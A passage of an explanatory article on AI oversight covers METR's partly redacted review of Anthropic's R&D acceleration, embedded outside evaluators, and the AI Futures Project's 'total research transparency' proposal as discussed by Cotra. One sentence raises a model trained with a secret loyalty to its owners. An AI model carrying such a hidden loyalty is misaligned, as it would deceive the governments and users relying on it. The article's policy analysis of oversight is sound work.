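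But outsiders need to know the cause of the speedup to judge whether it will continue. METR found no significant bottleneck to faster progress, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most for forecasts.

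The arrangement still let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have discovered this from public documents. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models.

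In September Anthropic had also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. It said they would have access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. McCandlish described this as separate from METR's study. An evaluator who works at a lab every day could notice things that a questionnaire would not cover. But their findings could hurt Anthropic, so the value of the arrangement depends on who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. If the company can redact their reports as it redacted METR's, the public will again get conclusions without most of the evidence.

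### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project would remove most of these restrictions. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. Its central mechanism is "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, experimental results and designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customer data would stay private.

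Cotra thought this would make AI much easier to govern. Scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts mattered, and could discuss them with anyone from the start. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could look to see whether a company was using it. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a reason to expose a rival. A company would also find it much harder to train a model with a secret loyalty to its owners and sell it to a government or army.

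Cotra pointed out that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Every algorithmic secret would become public at once. Companies might then do less research, as Bostrom warned, but that could help Plan A, which is meant to slow development.

The methods would also reach people outside the agreement, who would still need chips, but fewer each year. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of algorithmic progress, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 after four years. Total transparency would give a small group those improvements without having to develop them, so governments would have to track ever smaller collections of chips. If the plan slowed algorithmic progress, governments would have more time to do so.

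Either country could also leave the agreement and keep what it had learned from the other. The United States would then be in a race with a smaller lead than it had before signing, which is the situation the plan was supposed to prevent. Sharing in stages, with the most useful methods last, would reduce that risk but delay the scrutiny that Cotra valued.

Cotra called total transparency "a very tall order" and expected that a more limited system of outside auditors would be necessary. She thought such a system could help a lot, particularly with evaluators embedded in the labs. But she also thought anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the most powerful AI systems.
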